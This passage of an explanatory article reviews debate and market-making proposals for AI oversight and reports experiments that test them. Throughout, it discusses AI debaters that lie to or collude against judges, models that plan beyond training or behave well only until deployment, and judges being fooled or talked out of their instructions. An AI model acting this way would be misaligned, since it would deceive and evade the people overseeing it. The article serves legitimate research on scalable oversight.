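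Demski said he felt much better about this version. It uses an AI's ability to search for arguments that people would accept but couldn't have found, and relies on the opponent to catch misleading ones. Christiano replied that debate and factored cognition seem equivalent in the limit. In factored cognition, a person with a few minutes to answer a question can pass parts of it to others with the same few minutes, who can do the same, and so on without end. That group could easily work out the best play in a debate before a judge with equally little time, and such a judge could decide a debate about what the group would conclude.

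The equivalence assumes that debaters can find the best line of play, and Demski doubted that they always could. An argument might branch so deeply that no debate of practical length would reach its one flaw. When he read further into the 2019 rules, he recognised much the same concern in the long computation problem, which Barnes and colleagues had not solved either.

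## Paying for each statement or for a change in belief

Demski set out his more modest case for debate in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (December 2020). It assumes only that somebody can explain to a person what is wrong with a bad proposal or argument, and does not rely on factored cognition. To use this assumption, Demski had the judge score each turn separately instead of giving a single verdict at the end of the debate.

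### Every bad argument has a defeater

Demski starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety writer. Armstrong suggests that if an option would be terrible by a person's own values, there is always some way to explain why to that person. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He says the conjecture isn't clearly true or false, but asks what it would mean for something to violate our values if nobody could ever explain to us how it did.

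A judge with a reliable source of defeaters could choose the best-looking option without much danger. But a designer can't create such a source just by training a model to attack proposals, because the model would learn to produce objections that convince people, whether or not they are sound. Demski therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too, and so on at every level. A second debater can then expose a false objection, if the payoffs reward it for doing so.

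Under his rules, Alice opens with a proposal. The debaters then take turns until neither has anything to add or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement decisively defeats the previous one, assuming that nobody will defeat the new statement. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Unconvincing statements and concessions score nothing. The points add up over the debate.

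Demski's example is a person who finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it.

| Turn | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Bob: your next flat might not allow pets, so buy doughnuts for your colleagues | −2 | +1 |
| Alice: your friend Sally would take the kitten, and your colleagues avoid doughnuts | +1 | −2 |
| Bob concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

If Bob had conceded straight away, both debaters would have finished on 0. Each successful attack removes a point from their combined score, so a quarrel hurts them both. Bob also has a reason to stop once Alice has answered him, because each false objection risks another 2 points, whatever happened earlier. If the judge instead gave a single verdict at the end, a losing debater would have nothing to lose by inventing more objections.

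The judge in this scheme assesses every claim on its merits. Demski accepts that this may limit debate to problems whose solutions a judge can check (NP), instead of the harder problems in PSPACE. He uses the extra rounds to correct the judge's mistakes, whereas the 2018 proof uses them to extend debate to harder problems. He suggests that if NP proved too limited, the judge could hold further debates to help settle the original one.

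### Why a defeat costs two points

Suppose Bob has no honest objection left. He can concede for 0 points or offer a false defeater that the judge will accept for now. Let p be the probability that the debate stops before Alice can reply, and d the penalty for being defeated. If Alice is sure to refute him whenever the debate continues, Bob's false defeater is worth, on average,

1 − d(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and a penalty of 1, Bob's expected payoff from lying is +0.1. He should lie, because one time in ten he keeps the point he has just gained, and otherwise he only loses that point. With a penalty of 2, the expected payoff is −0.8, so he should concede.

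| Chance of stopping | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

A penalty of 1 deters such lies only if the debate is certain to continue. A penalty of 2 deters them only if p is below one half.

The calculation also assumes that Alice never misses a lie. If she refutes Bob only half the time when she gets the chance, his lie is worth +0.1 again, even with a penalty of 2 and a 10% chance of stopping. She has to succeed more than 56% of the time to make lying unprofitable.

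A larger penalty would deter more lies, but it would also deter some honest criticism. Suppose Alice has made a bad proposal and Bob can refute it truthfully, but Alice may then come up with a convincing false reply. With a 10% chance of stopping and a penalty of 2, Bob does better to keep quiet if he thinks the chance of such a reply is above 56%. With a penalty of 3, that threshold falls to 37%. These figures ignore any points from later turns. Demski roughly estimates that lying needs to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. For a general guarantee, even the easiest lie would have to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

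### Would the debaters spare each other?

Kovařík had already argued against payoffs of this kind in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a post from July 2020. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose the debate is even, with a win worth +1 and a loss worth −1. If the debater mentions the flaw, the judge gets confused in 10% of cases, and the debater wins 55% of the rest. If a confused judge declares a draw, mentioning the flaw is worth about +0.09 on average. If both debaters instead get a loss for confusing the judge, mentioning the flaw is worth about −0.01, so the debater does better to say nothing. Kovařík concludes that any departure from fully opposed payoffs will probably make debaters weigh exposing a flaw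 against protecting the total reward they share.

Demski replied that the example concerns an extra penalty for unclear debates, which his rules don't contain. But he accepted that the general worry applies if the debaters are not already honest. If a convincing false defeater always exists, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a debater can always gain 1 point by making its opponent lose 2, and both end up worse off if both do it. Unlike in the usual version, the players take turns and can leave at any time. Bob may therefore concede at once to a bad proposal to avoid what Alice would say if he attacked it.

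Honest debaters would also concede at once, because they would have nothing to object to. A designer therefore can't tell from very short debates whether the debaters are honest or just avoiding a dispute. Short debates also give the models little practice at refuting false objections.

Zero-sum payoffs don't rule out collusion either. A commenter on Kovařík's post pointed out that training may leave two debaters with different ideas of what winning is. One might want a human finger near the reward button, while the other wants no current to flow through it. They could then cooperate to get the button unplugged and pressed against someone's hand. Opponents who want exactly opposite things can still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Kovařík gave the example of a person who believes a piece of food is chocolate and an enemy who believes it is poison, so both want the person to eat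 it. He expected most such cases to disappear when the debaters are copies of the same model.

Demski saw one possible advantage in giving up zero-sum payoffs. If researchers could detect lying from a model's internal computations, they could penalize it, since nobody ever needs to lie under his rules. He thought such a penalty might stall ordinary debate, where he expected the second speaker to lie. The advantage depends on Bob being free to concede without offering an answer of his own.

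### Shah's argument for keeping the game zero-sum

In the discussion that followed, Shah argued that an ordinary verdict at the end would encourage honesty just as well under Demski's own assumptions. If every false argument has a defeater, an honest debater can always answer a dishonest one. The honest debater then wins if the debate lasts until the dishonest one runs out of convincing replies, even if the dishonest one keeps arguing.

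Demski worried about debates in which a convincing false reply is always available. Alice and Bob would then keep overturning each other's arguments until the debate stopped, and whoever spoke last would win. A debater with no honest reply left would have a reason to lie, because an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat. Demski had introduced free concession and the 2-point penalty to remove that reason.

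Shah replied that no payoff could make debate work in those cases. If every statement, true or false, has a convincing defeater, nothing the debaters can observe in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so any payoff based on the judge's reactions will leave a dishonest equilibrium alongside the honest one. Demski's payoffs could even make things worse. Alice could open with a lie, and Bob would concede because he knows she could defeat his true refutation with another lie. Under zero-sum rules, he would at least attack the first lie.

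Demski agreed that this was "really bad". He later added a note to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* conceding that he hadn't given much of an argument for preferring payoffs that are not zero-sum. He still hoped that false defeaters would be harder to find during training than true ones, even if both always exist. That would give designers some chance of steering debaters towards honesty, but he didn't claim to know how they could do so.

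### Market making

Earlier in 2020, Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* had proposed a different way to avoid a final winner. One model, the predictor, estimates how likely a human judge is to answer "yes" to a question after reading all the arguments. A second model, the trader, then writes an argument to move that prediction as far as it can, in either direction. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat this until the predictions settle. The judge then reads everything the trader wrote and states a final probability, p*.

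If pₜ is the prediction at step t, the trader's payoff for that step is

|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|,

and the predictor's penalty is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ).

This penalty is a form of the logarithmic scoring that Barnes and Christiano used for debates about probabilities. It is lowest when the prediction equals the judge's final belief. In an invented example, the judge ends a debate 60% sure that an old map is genuine.

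| Prediction | Trader's next argument | Trader's payoff | Predictor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | The ink matches the period | 0.50 | 0.865 |
| 0.80 | Forgers could still buy that ink a century later | 0.25 | 0.778 |
| 0.55 | A dated letter has the same watermark | 0.05 | 0.678 |
| 0.60 | Nothing new | 0 | 0.673 |

The trader argues for the map, then against it, then for it again, because its payoff depends only on the size of each change. The predictor's best initial estimate would have been 0.60. With training, it should learn to anticipate the arguments and predict the judge's eventual belief immediately. The designer then discards the trader and uses the predictor to answer questions. For open questions, the predictor assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write, and the trader's payoff measures how much those probabilities change.

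Hubinger took the name from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Someone with $30 could buy 100 shares in "genuine" at 30 cents each, then publish the argument about the ink. The price would rise to 80 cents, making the shares worth $80. If the price stays the same even though traders could profit this way, probably nobody has an argument left that would move it. Hubinger tentatively thought this could work somewhat better than debate, because the judge's belief has to hold up against every argument the trader can find, while a debate covers only the two positions the debaters defend.

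### A trader that doesn't plan ahead

Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Christiano eventually rejected the idea because the liar can earn more by releasing information in tiny pieces.

Suppose a trader knows four facts in favour of a claim and four against, each of which triples the odds in its direction. The prediction starts at 50%, and the predictor has not yet learned to expect further facts. If the trader gives all the favourable facts and then all the unfavourable ones, the prediction rises to about 99% and returns to 50%, and the trader earns 0.98 for the two changes. If the trader alternates favourable and unfavourable facts, the prediction moves between 50% and 75% eight times, and the trader earns 2.

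Hubinger therefore wants the trader to be myopic, so that it maximises only the payoff from its next statement. A myopic trader gives all four favourable facts at once, because that earns 0.49 immediately, while a single fact earns only 0.25.

Hubinger regards the need for myopia as an advantage. A model that cares about what happens after training might behave well only until people deploy it, so developers would like to rule out such long-term plans. But a debater has to plan several turns ahead to win, so they would have to check that its planning stops at the end of the debate. For a trader or predictor, any planning over several steps would be a warning sign, and Hubinger thinks this is considerably easier to detect than where a debater's planning stops. He proposes asking the judge, with the predictor's help, how likely each model is to be non-myopic, and adding that probability to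 the model's penalty. Demski noted that his own payoffs also allow more myopic training, because a statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction and the opponent's next reply.

### Objections to market making

A settled belief may still be false. Hubinger acknowledges that, as in debate, people might find a false argument more persuasive than any true one. He hopes cross-examination will help, since the trader could question a saved copy of itself, expose an earlier lie and earn a reward for moving the prediction back. One commenter described a trader whose first message persuades the judge to stop reading. No later argument can then reach the judge, so the prediction settles. The commenter noted that debate seems open to this trick too.

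Shah objected that market making can settle fewer questions than debate. A debate can settle the sum of a long list by halving the list, but a trader would have to show the judge the entire list, because the judge has no reason to believe the trader's claims about half of it.

Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the predictor's own answers. To show that eight numbers add up to 31, the trader could point out that the predictor gives 9 for the first half and 22 for the second. If the predictor is right about short lists, this method makes it right about longer ones. Shah replied that the judge would be trusting answers that nobody has checked, and early in training many of them would be wrong. Another commenter added that the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the list. A list of 1,024 numbers requires 1,023 additions, and if each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the whole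 chain is correct only 36% of the time.

Shah also doubted that training would end where Hubinger wanted, with the predictor giving the right answer immediately and the trader earning nothing. In Shah's example, the judge estimates how many of a large number of tossed coins landed heads, but can look at only a few. The judge counts each hidden coin as half a head, so revealing any coin moves the estimate by half a head. If the trader picks coins at random, the predictor can't anticipate which ones the judge will see, so the trader keeps earning.

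Hubinger responded that a trader which chooses its habits to keep the predictor uncertain isn't myopic in his sense. Shah thought the training itself might produce this behaviour, whereas zero-sum debate has a well-defined equilibrium for self-play to approach. Hubinger suggested extra oversight to prevent the behaviour, but said nobody yet knew whether this would work.

### Later tests

Few researchers followed up on the proposal. In 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's page for the tag *Market making (AI safety technique)* was still a stub listing three posts. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small version for a course on AI alignment and found that publicly available language models could play both parts. He had not yet implemented the training, and he writes that the project does not evaluate whether the proposal works.

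Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), using 16 language models and five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics. In each run, one copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued to change that probability as much as possible. They stopped each run after ten judgements, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, and compared the accuracy of the final answer with that of the first.

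The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on every set of questions. The averages for the GPT and Llama families rose by up to 5 points on some sets and fell by up to 1 point on the questions about justice. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though in some configurations debate improved more over its own starting point.

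These results provide little evidence about Hubinger's payoffs, because Gho and colleagues prompted the models without training them and had no human judge whose final belief the predictor had to forecast. The baseline was a model's first attempt, so some of the improvement may come from having several attempts. The stopping rule would treat 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as settled, although the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both copies would act in good faith and did not explore how the method performs with deceptive ones.

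*Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a related market that pays people for evidence as well as predictions. When no outside event can settle a question, the market settles it using the submitted evidence. The paper proves that participants can gain at most a small amount by misreporting their beliefs or withholding evidence. But someone still has to verify the evidence, and the paper proposes a language model as the judge.

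## Judges who set the instructions aside

A judgement rule only works if the judge applies it. Joe Collman's *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (27 January 2021) argues that very capable debaters could talk a human judge out of applying it. Collman first wondered what instructions to give the judge, then decided that the real question was how the judge would act. He concluded that the judge will do whatever the debaters can persuade the judge to do.

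Collman calls this the question-ignoring argument. It applies to any debate where the judge is human and the answers are in free-form language. He was more than 99% confident that the problem exists when debaters play optimally before a judge who cares about consequences. He was about 70% confident that he hadn't missed a trivial fix and that designers can't safely ignore the problem.

### Two plus two

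Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice says 4. Bob describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that rewarding his message would be best for the world. The instructions tell the judge to select the response that best answers the question, which is plainly Alice's. Collman expects the judge to choose Bob, for these reasons:

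1. A judge who cares about consequences is always asking, underneath, which ruling would do the most good.
2. When enough is at stake, the judge acts on that concern instead of the instructions.
3. Debaters who play optimally always have hugely valuable information to offer, so enough is always at stake.
4. The most valuable thing they could say seldom has anything to do with the question.
5. The judge has already read Bob's plan, but rewarding it will encourage more messages like it.

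Bob could also say "4" and then give his plan. Collman replies that if messages have a maximum length, every character used for the answer leaves one fewer for something more valuable. That matters little in this example, where the answer is a single character, but it matters more when a proper answer would fill most of the message.

### Would a judge put results before rules?

A judge who chooses Bob might not be breaking the 2018 instruction. Irving and colleagues asked the judge to reward the most true, useful information, and Bob's plan is more useful than "4". Later experiments gave judges narrower tasks. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge had to work out which of two answers the question's author had marked as correct. A narrower task makes departures from it obvious, but it doesn't stop a judge who thinks departing is worthwhile.

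Collman supports his view of judges with thought experiments and no data. Referees and examiners regularly apply rules when they would prefer a different result, though they seldom have much at stake. Barnes had already noticed student debaters telling judges it was their moral duty to vote a certain way. This shows that people try the tactic, but not how often it works.

### Is there something more valuable to say?

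The claim that debaters always have something better to offer holds most clearly for debaters with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power. Collman thinks it could also hold for real systems once they are better than their users at working out which question would be most useful to ask next. Even then, the gain from the other information would have to outweigh any harm the judge sees in breaking the rules. How soon that happens depends heavily on the judge, and the problem might not matter for a long time for a system with a narrow purpose.

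An obvious objection is that the judge could reward "4" today and ask about extinction tomorrow. Collman answers that delay can do enormous harm. By his own very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars out of humanity's reach every second, and the expected loss from extinction risks is far larger. A judge who gives much less weight to the distant future would find this unconvincing. Bob could use a different argument, though, as long as it persuades the judge.

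### Using the plan and still marking "4" correct

A commenter on the post pointed out that the judge can use both messages whichever wins. The judge could act on Bob's plan and still mark "4" as the correct answer. Collman agreed, which is why his argument depends on what the debaters learn from the ruling.

He compares the situation to a debate in a burning building about what time to have lunch. Alice says there is a fire and convinces the judge, while Bob suggests one o'clock. The judge learns about the fire whoever wins, but rewarding Bob would train the system to discuss lunch the next time there is a danger nobody has noticed. The example also weakens the objection about waiting, because people who don't know about a fire won't ask about it.

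The commenter also argued that if teaching the system to ignore questions is bad, a sensible judge will see that and refuse to do it, and if it isn't bad, there is no problem. Collman replied that a judge can think it bad in general and still think this case is an exception, sometimes correctly. People can't commit in advance to never making exceptions. The correct exceptions make the mistaken ones harder to detect, because an ignored question is no longer strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the system. Requiring an overseer to approve exceptions doesn't solve this, since a debater could try to persuade the overseer too.

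The harm to training is a consequence too, so it gives the judge a reason to follow the rules. Collman finds this plausible, but thinks it better supports a judge who rewards the direct answer only some of the time, depending on the question. But for any one question, a judge who chooses at random wouldn't get a mixture of answers from well-trained debaters. Suppose a direct answer beats a valuable non-answer 70% of the time, and two messages of the same kind each win half the time. Debaters then always do best to answer directly. If the direct answer wins only 30% of the time, they always do best to ignore the question. When the question is as trivial as 2 + 2, Bob can also argue that the system only needs practice at answering important questions.

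This reason for rewarding Bob disappears once the judge knows that training has stopped. One reader thought the debaters might keep ignoring questions out of habit. Collman expected a system good enough to answer general questions to notice the change and start answering again.

### Nobody has to lie

Another commenter expected optimal debaters to attack the judge's mind directly, perhaps leaving the judge in a trance or unable to function. Collman accepted that debate can fail in many ways, but said that his argument applies even when debate otherwise works. A judge who comes to believe only true statements, hears a balanced case and is not manipulated can know that "4" is the better answer and still decide that Bob should win.

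Refuting lies therefore doesn't solve the problem. Alice can't expose a falsehood in a plan that would work, and the judge hasn't made a factual mistake for her to correct.

Over a longer debate, the same incentive could still leave the judge with poorly checked claims. At each turn, a debater can either support its earlier claims or offer something new and valuable. Collman expects debaters to support each claim only until a new one would impress the judge more. The judge might end up with a list of promising ideas and little evidence for any of them. Such a list could be useful if people can test the ideas cheaply and safely. But if Bob says an experiment carries little risk, Alice may gain more by proposing another experiment than by checking his claim.

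### How training would change

Collman regards this mainly as a problem during training. He wouldn't mind the finished system ignoring questions if it always supplied the information that would do the most good. He expects debaters to move away from the question gradually. They might begin by clarifying it, then adjust it, generalise it and add extra material, and eventually leave it out.

By then, the designers would have lost their main way of steering the training. They normally train a system on something new by asking it different questions, but a system that ignores the question would respond only to changes in the world. They also could no longer keep debates safe by choosing questions on which honesty reliably wins or a false answer would do no harm. A dishonest debater could pick any subject that suited the judge's biases, and Collman suspects that many judges would favour a message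 promising to save the world.

### Possible remedies

Collman lists several remedies but thinks most are unpromising. One is to discard the debate's output whenever a person judges it, use the ruling for training, and show people only outputs judged by an AI that predicts human rulings. Bob then can't argue that his message should win so that people can act on it. He can still argue that rewarding it will improve later messages, so he still wins in the arithmetic example.

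The designer could instead look for a judge who believes in following rules whatever the consequences. Collman calls this imaginary judge Kant 2.0, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. He worries that a capable debater might persuade the judge to care about consequences, and that a judge who never made exceptions might reward a correct answer that contained dangerous information. A second judge could screen answers for danger. Collman also doubts that anyone would follow the rules in every circumstance, and he wouldn't want a system trained on the values of someone who did.

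One reader thought a less reflective judge who doesn't consider what a ruling teaches the debaters would be enough. Collman answered that the judge doesn't have to think of this unaided, because a debater will explain it.

Restricting the answers to fixed options, such as the assigned "yes" and "no" discussed in 2020, would largely remove the problem in practice. Bob can't offer his plan as an answer if the only options are 3 and 4, though in principle he could still persuade the judge that choosing 3 would have better consequences. But debate would then work well only for questions whose possible answers people can list beforehand. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick one answer out of about a million, but that requires twenty debates instead of one, and somebody has to find suitable questions. Collman also warns that fixed options can be unsafe when the only safe answer is that the question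 rests on a misunderstanding.

A third agent could argue for following the rules. Collman points out that training this agent would probably require a human judge, which would bring back the original problem. If a reliably persuasive case for the rules existed, the debaters would know it too, and one of them could win by answering the question directly and making that case. If they all ignore the question, they must expect the case to fail more often than not. The third agent might still succeed, say, 30% of the time, so it could serve as a last defence but wouldn't solve the problem.

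Collman concluded that getting reliable answers from very capable debaters seemed to require a judge that isn't human. This judge would have to serve human values within fixed limits, without deciding in each debate what would be best for the world. A model that predicts human rulings wouldn't work, because it would also predict the rulings in which humans set the instructions aside. He didn't know how to build a suitable judge, though he thought it might be possible.

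Kenton and colleagues give their AI judge narrow instructions. Their prompt limits the ruling to whether Alice's answer is correct, tells the judge to ignore persuasive language, and doesn't mention the good a ruling might do. But an AI judge can have other weaknesses. They report that a model trained on an AI judge's rewards can learn to fool the judge into giving high ones, though adding a debate opponent reduces this.

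### Judging one step at a time

The rules that Barnes and colleagues developed may offer some protection, because the judge decides one small dispute and reads little else. To persuade a judge to ignore the instructions, Bob would probably need a long argument about extinction, training and the value of his plan. A judge who sees only one step of that argument might read the conclusion "do not follow the rules" without the reasons for it. Collman thinks this judge will probably follow the rules unless the visible step argues persuasively against them.

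Separate judging protects judges only if they neither see nor remember the rest of the debate, since otherwise the argument can build up from one step to the next. Each debater might have only about 1,000 characters to address the judge of a single step. Collman is reluctant to claim that a superintelligent system couldn't persuade a carefully chosen and trained judge within that limit. He expects separate judging only to delay the problem until debaters are more capable.

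### What experiments can show so far

Collman suggested testing the argument and asked for designs that wouldn't assume its conclusion. No published experiment appears to have done this with human judges. Most debate experiments couldn't detect the effect, because they offer the judge fixed answers. Carro and colleagues, for instance, collected 507 decisions from people who each chose between two given statements. None of them could reward a message that ignored the question, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

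The closest evidence comes from an experiment without any debate. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to label 1,520 responses safe or unsafe. They then repeated the task with an added sentence, telling the judges either that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. On responses to requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, these sentences lowered the average share marked unsafe by 1 to 4 percentage points.

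The largest drop on that set came from a version of the model DeepSeek-R1 when it judged subtly harmful responses. It marked 33.1% of them unsafe when told nothing about consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. A judge weighing consequences should have become stricter, since releasing a harmful model to millions of people is worse than withholding it. Gupta and colleagues therefore suspect that the leniency comes from a trained habit of avoiding conflict. On a second set of safety questions, however, the same sentence about wide release made two of the three judges slightly stricter on average.

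## Tests of debate without training the debaters (2022–2026)

From 2022, researchers tested debate by having people or existing language models argue, then counting how often a judge picked the correct answer. In the experiments below, the researchers did not train the debaters on the judge's rulings. The experiments all used a form of honest judging, but they differed in who chose the sides, how much the judge could see and how the researchers scored the participants.

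### Arguments that did not help readers

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assigned each to a paid writer. Each writer argued for their answer in up to 500 characters, picked one to three supporting snippets from the story, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose that answer. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. They received 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right.

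Judges did better with the snippets than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help them further. In a later survey, a quarter of the judges said they distrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might not have helped because the writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's argument.

The same researchers tested this explanation in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by adding counter-arguments. Judges now had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. The scoring made answering worthwhile only if a judge was at least 60% sure, a threshold the researchers later raised to 75%. For example, awarding 1 point for a right answer and deducting 1.5 points for a wrong one would make a judge break even at 60% confidence,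 and deducting 3 points would raise the threshold to 75%.

| Confidence needed to answer | Saw arguments and counter-arguments | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference at either threshold. In both experiments the judges could look things up in the story themselves, so they had less need for the arguments. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since the arguments the researchers rated averaged more than 7 out of 10, and those for correct answers scored higher.

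### Hiding the story and scoring the judge

Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University reported the first positive result on this kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They also used QuALITY stories, but the judge never saw them. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging.

The software assigned the two answers to the debaters at random. The judge stated an initial probability for each answer, and the debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, everyone took turns. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as genuine. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. After every round, the judge updated the probabilities and decided whether to continue.

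The judge's score was

S = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. The best possible score is 0. Suppose the judge continues twice and ends up 80% sure of Alice's answer. If Alice is right, the score is log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.42. If Bob is right, it is log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 = −2.42.

The first part of the formula is a proper scoring rule, the same logarithmic kind that Barnes and Christiano had used for debaters. Ignoring the length penalty, a judge who is 80% sure scores −0.72 on average by reporting 80%, −0.92 by reporting 95%, and −0.85 by reporting 60%.

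The penalty for length encourages the judge to stop when another round is unlikely to help much. Without it, a judge could continue until the debaters had quoted the entire story. If a judge at 80% expects the next round to end at either 90% or 60%, continuing improves the average score by 0.09, which is more than the penalty of 0.05. If the round would only move the judge to 85% or 75%, it improves the average score by 0.01, and the judge should stop.

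Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for its answer. If the judge ends at 80% for Alice, she scores −0.32 and Bob scores −2.32. The game is not zero-sum, because the two scores add up to −2.64 here but to −2 if the judge ends at 50%. Compared with leaving the judge at 50%, a debater also loses more from a heavy defeat than it gains from a clear win. A debater with an even chance of ending at 90% or 10% averages −1.74, but scores −1 if the judge ends at 50%. In training, this could give two debaters a reason to keep the judge undecided if neither was confident of winning. In the experiment, the scores determined places on leaderboards.

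Because honest debaters also make mistakes, Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to give exposed lies the maximum penalty. Judges still usually ruled strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, such as when a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied, or when the honest debater had misread the story. Demski's rule against the first exposed falsehood would have required judges to make these mistakes.

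| Who argued | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human consultant | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who answered "50%" and stopped immediately would score −1. On average, only the judges of debates between people scored higher. The others were right more often than chance, but they lost points for long sessions and misplaced confidence.

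Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, and when human consultants did so, they deceived the judge in 40% of cases. In 52% of judges' mistakes after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two human debaters combined (402 characters against 362), so the benefit of an opponent came from which lines the judge saw and how much the judge could trust the claims about them.

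Debate gave no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4, which was poor at both. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. GPT-4 was also unconvincing as a consultant when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy and AI debaters partway through the study, and the group of participants changed over those months.

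### More persuasive language models

The result for AI debaters changed within a few months. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden stories, assigned sides and verified quotations, but put more effort into making the models persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second model that had not seen the story chose the one that seemed most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. A consultant got 300 words per round to keep the total equal.

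| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human judges gave a confidence between 5% and 95%, so Khan and colleagues could also check how reliable these figures were. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. A judge who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, and a lower average is better. Judges scored better in debates than in consultancies. When the researchers discarded rulings made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the debates, and accuracy on those rose to 94%. A designer could do the same in training by withholding rewards when the judge is unsure.

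Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Judges became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. The results support the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on these questions.

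Most of the help came from the quotations. The language model judge was more accurate when the debaters could submit only quotations than when it also read their arguments, and it did worst with arguments alone. A debater defending a wrong answer can write a persuasive argument for it, but can quote only what is in the story. These results fit the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where snippets helped and arguments didn't.

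### Why debate gains less when nothing is hidden

A judge who hasn't read a story may know nothing about the answer, so a single line can settle the question. If Bob leaves that line out, Alice can quote it, and the software confirms that the quote is real. The judge can benefit from this without being good at reasoning.

When the judge can see the whole problem, the debaters have no hidden facts to reveal. They can still point out a mistake in a calculation or a gap in an argument, but the judge has to understand the criticism and recognise that it is correct. A judge who can do that may also be able to solve the problem alone.

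Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which came before the training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. They used nine sets of questions, hiding an article from the judge in three and hiding nothing in the other six. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the sides.

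That is a weak test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a consultant with an assigned side argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also compared debate with a judge who answers the question without a debate. When the judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they could read the article.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge.

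| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from.

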